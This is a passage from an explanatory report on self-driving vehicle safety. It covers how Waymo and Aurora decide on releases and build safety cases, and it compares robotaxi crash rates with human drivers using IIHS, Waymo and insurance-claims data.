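The list combines outcome standards, such as predicted crash rates, with conduct standards, such as obeying traffic law. Favarò and colleagues call choosing between them a "false choice".

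For each of Waymo's twelve criteria, the responsible specialists recommend a target and report on the results. A committee of senior managers considers all the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. It has no formula for combining the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. One poor result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases.

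The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, limit the total mileage or allow more miles in one city than in another. Suppose that Waymo predicted one serious crash every 10 million miles but feared that the true rate might be five times higher. If it limited the first stage to 1 million miles, it would expect only half a serious crash even at the higher rate. Limiting the mileage reduces the total harm from a bad release, but not the risk to each pedestrian a car passes.

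A first stage without a serious crash would also be weak evidence of safety. Even at the higher rate, there would be about a 61% chance of no serious crash in the first million miles. The company therefore has to watch for more common warning signs, such as near misses and unexpected braking.

Aurora ties its decision more explicitly to the safety case. When the system passes the tests for a requirement, staff add the results to the case and close the claim. If it fails, the company's Safety Review Board can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk another way or accept it. Aurora said it would not start driverless operations until the case was closed. It reported that the case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, was 97% closed at the end of October 2024, and says it has since closed cases for several releases.

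The 97% measures how complete the safety case was, not how safe the truck was, and the remaining 3% may have included the hardest problems. A closed case can also contain risks the board knows about and has accepted.

Some of the evidence is also less impressive than it sounds. Aurora simulated 29 fatal crashes on the Dallas–Houston route in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the conflict, and reported that the system would have prevented all of them. As with Waymo's simulations in Chandler, much of that result comes from the system not repeating the human driver's mistake.

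### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a robotaxi is passing a row of parked vehicles on a street with a 30 mph limit. A woman steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead. The ADS takes half a second to detect her and begin braking, then slows by 8 metres per second every second.

If the car is travelling at 30 mph, it hits her at about 22 mph. At 20 mph, it stops 2.5 metres short of her, or 1.6 metres short if the software fails to detect her in one extra frame. If the software fails to detect her for ten more frames, the car hits her at 20 mph, before it has begun to brake.

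The developer might claim that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk to people who step out from behind parked vehicles. A simplified safety case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows down where parked vehicles hide the pavement | Recorded speeds on such streets | The recordings include few streets near schools |
| It detects a person within half a second | Track tests with dummies, and recordings of real pedestrians | Every dummy was the size of an adult |
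| It can brake as hard as assumed | Braking tests | The road was dry and the tyres were new |
| A backup works if a sensor or brake fails | Tests in which engineers disconnect parts | The main part and its backup share a power supply |
| The company will notice if performance gets worse | Automatic reports of near misses | The software cannot report a pedestrian it never detected |

ISO 26262 is most useful for the claim about backups. ISO 21448 covers the case in which properly working sensors fail to detect the child. UL 4600 also covers the worn tyres and the missing reports, which depend on how the company runs its fleet.

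To support the claim that the car slows down beside parked vehicles, the developer would need evidence, perhaps from comparing the car's speeds with those of careful drivers on the same streets. A comparison like the one in the Chandler simulations would not support the claim, because the model driver starts at the car's own speed.

It would also have to decide what the car should assume about people it cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that assumed the worst behind every obstacle could hardly drive normally. Their formal rules therefore let it assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not run out. That assumption may be reasonable on a main road at night, but it is a poor one outside a school at half past eight in the morning. A car mathematically proven to follow the rules could still hit a child who ran out, and the proof would remain valid.

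Slowing down cannot remove the risk entirely. To stop for someone who steps out 5 metres ahead, the car would have to pass every parked van at no more than 13 mph. Most careful people drive faster than that on an ordinary street, so the company has to accept some risk or have its cars travel very slowly. The safety case should state which risk the company has accepted and why.

### Who checks the case?

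The company that wants to release the system usually writes the safety case, sets the targets and decides whether it has met them. Even honest staff may look harder for reasons to proceed than for reasons to stop. Partly to reduce this bias, a team of safety experts at Waymo writes the case separately from the people who developed the safety methods, and another reviewer checks it, but all of them are inside the company. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but allows a company to use its own, and Koopman says the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable.

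Both companies have since brought in outsiders. The testing company TÜV SÜD spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance, reviewing policies and interviewing staff to check that people applied them consistently. Waymo (2025) reported that the safety case programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met an international standard for them. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a sound process for writing its safety case, but it did not independently measure how safely the cars drive.

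Aurora's audit examined the claims more directly. Edge Case, a safety consultancy, reviewed the structure of the whole case over three months in 2026 and chose a sample of claims to examine in detail. It concluded that good evidence supported the claims it checked. But Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he does not choose projects or influence reports. The audit is better than none, though a regulator would normally want an assessor with fewer ties to the company.

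Outsiders can check little of this, because UL 4600 does not require companies to publish their safety cases. Favarò and colleagues name Waymo's criteria but not its numerical targets, so readers can't tell how rare a crash has to be before the company calls the risk "very low". They respond that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Neither reason would prevent a company from showing a regulator the full case in confidence.

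Unknown hazards are harder to address because nobody can test for a situation nobody has imagined. Waymo responds in part by tracking how often it discovers new kinds of high-severity situation. A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can use such records to estimate how often unseen kinds will occur. If a company has recorded 10,000 hazardous encounters, and 20 of them were of a kind it has seen only once, then roughly 20 in 10,000 future encounters, or 0.2%, will be of a kind it has never seen. The estimate falls as new kinds become rarer. But it assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it may fail when the fleet moves to a snowier city, and it does not measure how dangerous the unseen situations will be.

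Even a complete and honest safety case leaves open how much evidence is enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners' most fundamental difficulty was the lack of a generally effective way to decide when a system was safe enough. Practitioners also described gaps in the arguments for systems that learn from data. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to show that a system was ready. A safety case makes the decision easier to examine, but someone still has to choose the acceptable level of risk.

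### The driving test by comparison

At ten frames a second, a 40-minute British driving test would last 24,000 frames, whereas there is about one death on American roads for every 100 billion frames of driving. A faultless test therefore shows almost nothing about how often a driver, human or ADS, will have a fatal crash.

The driving test is still useful for people because the examiner can take a lot for granted. A learner who stops for an adult in a red coat will almost certainly stop for a child in a green one. She understands that cars hurt people, and her eyesight will not change overnight, as an ADS's perception can after a software update. These assumptions amount to an unwritten safety case, supported by long experience of other human drivers. An ADS developer has to provide evidence for each one.

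The human test also measures only whether a learner can drive carefully while someone is watching, not whether five years later she will text at the wheel or drive after drinking. If authorities demanded strong evidence of lifelong reliability before issuing a licence, hardly anyone could provide it.

But a driving examiner is at least independent of the learner, whereas at Waymo and Aurora, a board inside the company that built the ADS makes the final decision to release it.

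## Do automated vehicles crash less often than people?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than the average human driver in the same metropolitan areas, according to police records, airbag deployments and insurance claims. The answer is unknown for most other companies, mainly because they do not publish how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths.

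### The independent study

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger published in July 2026. It started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many reports described the same crash, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to report every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that occurred while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. That left 736 crashes with usable descriptions.

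For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

Teoh and colleagues based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes from the same areas and years, excluding freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so they did the same for human drivers, counting a collision between two cars twice. According to Waymo, police nationwide recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the crash rate instead of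 the crashed-vehicle rate would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it was.

The rates work out as follows:

- **Waymo:** 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- **Human drivers:** 901,525 crashed vehicles ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles
- **Ratio:** 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% lower

Chance affects any count as small as 64. The human count is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty, so the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 1 ÷ √64, or 0.125. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm, which is the same as dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e*^(1.96 × 0.125), or about 1.28 (the match with Waymo's crash rate is a coincidence). This gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, the same as the study's. If the counts are right, Waymo's crash rate was probably between 60% and 75% lower than the human rate.

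The results vary by city:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is too imprecise to show whether automated vehicles crash less often than people there. Two crashes in so few miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. In San Francisco, the same method as above gives a ratio between 0.44 and 0.96, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lower crash rate there.

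The difference in where Waymo and human drivers drove did not distort the overall result, even though Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles in the study and only 10% of Waymo's. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's miles. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

### How much depends on the filter

Deciding which crashes to count makes a much bigger difference. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes before the researchers applied their test of what a reasonable person would report. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked "yes" would put Waymo 88% below it. Waymo would match the human rate if a reasonable person would report about 203 of the 372 crashes, but the researchers found only 64 that met this test.

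Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found such signs for 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the "no" group is by far the largest, so 16% of it is a lot of crashes. If those percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, not 64, which would put their rate 59% below that of human drivers. This comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because people are probably quicker to call the police about a crash with a robotaxi than about one with a human-driven car.

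Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the filtering by using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to apply a written rule to the company's description of each crash. The model classified 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, to 79, its crash rate would still be 61% lower than the human rate.

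Jang's work also shows that the crash descriptions, which companies write themselves, often leave out relevant facts. Reports of 512 crashes named a police agency, but the model classed 240 of those crashes as not reportable, nearly always because the description did not mention the police. Towing can have the opposite effect and make too many crashes count as reportable, because a robotaxi with a broken sensor may need a tow truck after a bump that a person would drive away from. Operators had only their own vehicle towed in 791 crashes, whereas the other party's vehicle needed towing in 159.

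So the size of the reduction depends on judgement, and 68% is more precise than the evidence allows. But only a very large error in the filtering would reverse the result.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo uses the same federal reports but avoids much of the filtering problem by focusing on more serious crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, analyzed 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

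The company has since updated the figures regularly. At 220.6 million miles, in March 2026, it had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports. The September update covers 271.3 million miles in five areas, to the end of June:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
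| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo's count may rise, because the company classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" until it gets the report.

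Cumulative totals can hide a recent decline in safety, especially when a fleet is growing fast. Subtracting Waymo's March totals from its June totals leaves roughly 27 injury crashes over 50.7 million miles, compared with about 161 predicted by the benchmark. That is 83% fewer, so there is no sign that Waymo's cars became less safe as the service expanded that spring.

### Building the human benchmark

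Waymo makes three main adjustments to the human figures. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways.

Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2, which is what people would average if they divided their miles the same way. Waymo does this calculation with many small areas and publishes the data, so other researchers can repeat it.

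The third adjustment is for crashes that people never report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate it uses as a benchmark. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

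The airbag figures show an 82% reduction even without this correction. They are also less open to argument than injury counts, because nobody has to judge what qualifies as an injury. For an overall comparison, they are probably the best of Waymo's measures.

Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This keeps the comparison consistent, but if a robotaxi stopped abruptly and the two cars behind it hit each other, Waymo's rate would not include the crash.

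### Why the San Francisco results differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the headline IIHS figure for the city is 35% fewer crashes. Much of this gap arises because the IIHS figure also includes crashes without injuries. When Teoh and colleagues looked only at injury crashes there, they found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, or 76% fewer.

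The 35% figure may also make human drivers look too good. In the IIHS data, 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. One likely reason is that fewer minor crashes enter police records around San Francisco. California requires drivers to report damage above $1,000, whereas Arizona's threshold was $300. If many minor human crashes are missing from police records, comparing all crashes favours people, and comparing injury crashes is fairer.

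The rest of the gap comes mainly from differences between the benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably reflects geography. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco, and Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The benchmark also changes with where the cars drive. It fell from 7.25 in March to 6.71 in June, presumably because more of the driving was on quieter streets.

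For someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for a trip across San Francisco, Waymo's local benchmark is more relevant than an average that includes Oakland. But someone outside the company needs to check an adjustment this large. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, is 47% lower than the IIHS benchmark of 1.27.

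### Insurance claims

Insurance records don't depend on police reports or on judgements about what a reasonable person would do. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, in which someone demands compensation from the other driver's insurer. The insurer of a car hit from behind doesn't usually receive such a claim, so counting these claims measures fault more closely than counting all crashes.

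Their first study covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo says the study found 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers had, and no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), that study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

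The later study also tested whether Waymo had fewer claims simply because its cars were new. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, reductions almost as large as before. These figures imply that people in newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The age of ordinary cars therefore explains only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

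Claims data have their own biases. Some people never file claims, and others may be more willing to file one against a large technology company than against another driver. Waymo also took part in the research. But the claims evidence depends on different assumptions from the IIHS study, and unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce such similar results.

### What is known about other operators

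Waymo's record does not represent the whole industry. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with people driving for Uber. Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's had a higher one. The data covered only about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

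Zoox had 53 reported crashes between 2021 and 2024, and Teoh and colleagues judged that ten were, or might have been, serious enough for a person to report. Those ten crashes are impossible to interpret without knowing how far the cars drove. If they drove 1 million miles, they crashed more than twice as often as human drivers, but if they drove 10 million, they crashed less often than Waymo's cars.

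Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, not an ADS. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla reports that cars using it travel about 1.5 million miles for each minor collision away from highways, compared with 0.23 million for its US benchmark, and concludes that the system is about seven times safer than an average driver. These figures cover the software and a supervising person together, so they don't show how often Tesla's robotaxis would crash with nobody supervising. They also compare Tesla's drivers worldwide with American drivers in general, instead of with similar people in similar cars.

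The federal reports cover only American roads, so none of these studies provides evidence about robotaxis in China. A low crash rate in Phoenix doesn't show how often a different company's cars, such as Baidu's, crash in Wuhan.

To get around the missing mileage data, Jang compared the mix of crashes robotaxis have with the mix human drivers have. This method can include every company that reports to NHTSA, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do. Waymo still accounted for 79% of driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 if cars with a remote operator are included, and nearly all of them if they aren't.

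### What the average driver hides

Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the human benchmark does not make a car "safe", because the benchmark reflects how people actually drive, including their lapses, rather than how well they could drive. The careful and competent driver described in British and UN rules is a harder standard to meet.

Nobody has produced a good crash rate for sober drivers. Police record many of the crashes that involve alcohol, but no one records how many miles people drive sober, so researchers lack the mileage they need to calculate a rate. Waymo gives this as the reason it does not publish a sober benchmark. It also says that public data are not good enough for a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Chen and Shladover's Uber figures are the nearest substitute, but they are old and cover only San Francisco.

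A rough calculation from the IIHS data suggests that a person who never caused a crash would still be in more crashes per mile than Waymo's vehicles. Per million miles, human drivers are in 2.82 two-vehicle crashes, 0.63 crashes with three or more vehicles and 0.54 single-vehicle crashes. If one driver causes each crash, and other people hit the blameless driver as often as they hit anyone else, that driver would avoid half of the two-vehicle crashes, about a third of the larger ones and all of the single-vehicle ones. That leaves about 1.8 crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 1.28.

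This suggests that Waymo's cars cause few crashes and also avoid some that other people would have caused. It does not prove that they drive better than a careful person, who would also avoid some of those crashes by noticing that the car ahead was drifting or by leaving more room. Waymo's cars may also have had easier streets. Nearly half of their crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes, though police had not recorded the limit for almost a quarter of those. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. No one can say which group had the harder task without knowing how many miles each drove in each condition.

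Empty cars make automated vehicles' injury figures look better than their driving alone would. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the first figure to 44%. By this estimate, empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original gap in how often a crash caused an injury.

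Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of driving skill. It also can't explain the airbag results, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Empty trips add traffic, which could cause more crashes overall, but at Waymo's current injury rate, each mile of human driving would have to be replaced by more than five robotaxi miles before the number of injury crashes rose.

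Freeways are a larger gap in the evidence. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas happened on freeways and interstates, but both IIHS and Waymo exclude those roads. Waymo says it has driven only limited freeway miles and plans to report them separately once there are enough for a statistical comparison. Its published record therefore covers city streets, mostly in places with little or no snow.

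### Why deaths are hard to compare

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far an automated fleet would have to drive to show that it had a lower death rate than human drivers. If human driving results in *r* deaths per mile, a fleet that is equally dangerous has a probability of *e*^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without a death. This probability falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *r*, so a fleet that drives that far without a death has been shown, with 95% confidence, to have a lower death rate than human drivers.

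The lower the human death rate, the further a fleet has to drive to prove that it is safer than people. When that rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance was 275 million miles. At NHTSA's estimate of 1.10 for 2025, it is 272 million. In 2022, when the rate was 1.34 according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), about 224 million miles would have been enough.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the required distance. But the calculation works only if there are no deaths, and the national rate is the wrong benchmark for city streets.

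The IIHS data allow a better comparison. Human drivers in the study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. At the human rate from the study, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles studied. They had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

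Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. One or none for Waymo's cars would be good statistical evidence of a lower rate. Two would fall just short of the usual threshold, since a fleet no safer than people would have a 6% chance of having two or fewer. Waymo does not publish deaths separately. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so no more than about three can have been fatal, leaving aside any cases still marked "unknown". Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

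Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer than showing that it is lower than the human rate. To estimate a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 96 deaths, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² is 96. At the current human rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.7 billion miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, and at that pace they would need more than 40 years to drive that far. The fleet is growing, so it could cover the distance sooner, but if its cars are safer than people, deaths will be rarer and it will have to drive farther. Serious-injury crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, but a fleet that prevented many serious injuries would not necessarily reduce deaths by the same proportion.

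There have been too few deaths, in circumstances too different from one another, to calculate a reliable death rate. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but an employee was in the driver's seat, so it was not a driverless trip. Between July 2021 and December 2024, companies reported no fatal crashes to NHTSA in which an ADS was driving. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's published comparison, so even a later update would not include this death. A count of fatal crashes involving driverless cars would treat it the same as a crash in which a robotaxi ran a red light and killed someone.

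## Which human errors does automation remove, and which must be designed out?

Crashes caused purely by drinking, falling asleep or using a phone should stop once an ADS does the driving. Speeding, tailgating and misjudged gaps will stop only if engineers build the system to avoid them. Researchers at IIHS estimated in 2020 that better perception and freedom from impairment would by themselves prevent about a third of crashes. Waymo's cars have done much better than that, which suggests the company has designed out many of the other errors. But automation can bring inattention back when a car still needs a person to supervise it.

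### The one-third estimate

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) asked how many crashes would remain if automated vehicles perceived the road better than people but otherwise made the same mistakes. They reanalysed NHTSA's crash causation survey, counting all the driver-related factors in each crash instead of only the critical reason. They sorted these factors into five categories, and IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives examples.

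| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% involved only these errors |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for the conditions, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Swerving the wrong way, overcorrecting | 23% |
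| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, wrongly assuming that someone will stop | 17% |

The last three rows exclude crashes in the first two, but they overlap with one another because a driver can make several errors in one crash.

The researchers assumed that every vehicle was automated and that its sensors never failed. They then removed crashes that involved an incapacitated driver or in which the only errors were in sensing or perceiving. If a driver had been speeding while looking at a phone, the crash stayed in the count, because an automated vehicle might still speed. The removed crashes made up 33% of the total. Of the other 67%, about 2% were unavoidable and 4% had unknown causes, according to RK Motors' *IIHS Study*, a repost of a *Car and Driver* article.

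Some experts thought even a third was optimistic. In AP's *Study*, a news report on the research, robotics professor Missy Cummings said that cameras, radar and lidar could all miss the same obstacle, and that no driverless car company had reliably solved this.

The estimate is probably too low for deaths, though. The survey included few fatal crashes, which more often involve alcohol, so automation that eliminated only impaired and inattentive driving could prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

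### The industry's objection

PAVE (2020), a coalition whose members include Waymo, Ford and General Motors, objected on the day the study came out. It argued that companies can program an ADS never to speed or break traffic laws, and that the study linked those behaviours to 38% of crashes. Adding that 38% to the 34% in the study's first published version gives 72%, which PAVE considered much closer to the technology's potential. In a longer reply, described in Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, PAVE compared the study's reasoning to saying that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round".

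PAVE's sum counts a crash as preventable if the ADS removes any one of its causes, whereas Mueller and colleagues required the ADS to remove all of them. Both rules are too simple. If a speeding driver misjudged a gap and crashed, driving at the legal speed might have prevented the crash or only made it less severe.

The study's figures give a rough range under the stricter rule. About 61% of crashes involved a planning, predicting or execution error and would remain after the first two groups were removed. Between 23% and 40% of all crashes involved a predicting or execution error, depending on how much the two overlap. An ADS that made no planning errors would therefore prevent another 21% to 38% of crashes, for a total of 54% to 71%. PAVE's figure is just above the top of that range, even though PAVE assumes only that the ADS avoids speeding and illegal manoeuvres.

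IIHS did not deny that engineers could remove these errors. Jessica Cicchino told AP that the number of crashes prevented would depend heavily on programming, and that cars that obeyed every traffic law would prevent more. According to Claims Journal (2020), she said the aim was to show that automated cars would not bring massive safety benefits unless their makers dealt with these other errors. So IIHS and PAVE mostly disagreed about whether companies could be relied on to do so. IIHS worried that passengers would want to get somewhere quickly and that companies would oblige them. PAVE replied that no developer had even hinted at offering passengers such a choice.

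Obeying the law would not prevent every crash. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a woman driving a 1993 Toyota Camry round a downhill bend in the rain, at close to the 40 mph limit. The car hit standing water about a quarter of an inch deep, slid across the oncoming lane and struck a utility pole. Investigators coded the rear tyres, which had no tread left, as the critical reason for the crash, but they also recorded that she was going too fast for the conditions. An ADS that kept to the speed limit but did not slow down for the rain could have crashed in the same way.

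### Waymo's record by crash type

Waymo publishes its injury crashes by type, along with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The main types, to the end of June 2026, were:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
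| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Junctions account for nearly half of the total reduction. People crash there because they fail to see another car, misjudge a gap or run a red light, so better perception alone would still leave many of these crashes. The figures also suggest that Waymo's cars avoid crashes that other people start. Waymo had 15 junction crashes, against a benchmark of 404. The benchmark counts both vehicles in a two-car collision, so a fleet that started no junction crashes but avoided none that others started would still have about half of the benchmark figure, or roughly 200.

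Single-vehicle crashes are the clearest test of a driver's own conduct, because there is no other driver to blame. Common human causes include taking a bend too fast, drinking and falling asleep. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with no one inside to be hurt, which lowers its injury figures for these crashes but not its airbag figures. In Waymo's place, human drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Waymo had none.

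Empty cars cannot explain the fall in pedestrian crashes, because the injured person is usually outside the vehicle. Constant attention probably helps, as does slowing down or giving way before an emergency develops, but the figures do not show how much each contributes.

Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, probably because another driver can run into a car however well it drives. Each two-car crash of this kind involves one car that hits and one that is hit, so a fleet that never hit anyone, but was hit as often as human-driven cars are, would have half the benchmark figure, or about 85 crashes. Waymo had 88, which is about what one would expect if its cars rarely hit the car in front, though it doesn't prove that they never did. The figure also gives no sign that other drivers hit Waymo's cars unusually often.

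The airbag data fit this explanation, because a front-to-rear crash is more likely to set off the airbags of the car behind. In Waymo crashes that set off any vehicle's airbags, the Waymo's own airbags deployed about one time in six, compared with about two in three for a human driver's car.

Head-on crashes may follow a similar pattern, since an ADS has little room to escape if an oncoming car crosses into its lane. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 for the human benchmark, but this difference could be due to chance.

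Crash type is an imperfect proxy for cause. A left-turn crash might happen because the driver was drunk, looked but missed a motorcycle, or thought the other car was farther away. A rear-end crash might happen because the driver was using a phone or following too closely, or because the car in front braked needlessly. Reading individual crash reports can give a better idea of the cause. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 recent crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles, and judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault involved a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

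Across all crash types, Waymo's injury crashes were 82% below the benchmark, a larger reduction than either IIHS or PAVE estimated. The comparison is inexact because the older estimates cover all towaway crashes nationwide and assume that every vehicle is automated. Waymo's cars share city streets with human drivers, which Cicchino expected to reduce the benefit. PAVE was therefore right that a company could build an ADS to avoid far more than perception errors. But Waymo's results don't show that every company will, and they don't contradict the IIHS study, which was about systems that copy human choices.

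### Choosing how cautiously to drive

Engineers have to weigh caution against delay. IIHS recommends that automated cars drive more slowly than people would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor. Suppose an ADS starts to brake half a second after detecting a hazard, then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 6 metres from 15 mph. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph for 100 metres outside a school adds about six seconds to the trip.

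Doing the same beside every row of parked cars would be harder to justify to passengers. If parked cars lined half of a five-mile route, a 12-minute trip at 25 mph would take 16 minutes. A company could reserve this caution for the riskiest places and times, but the software would then have to recognise them.

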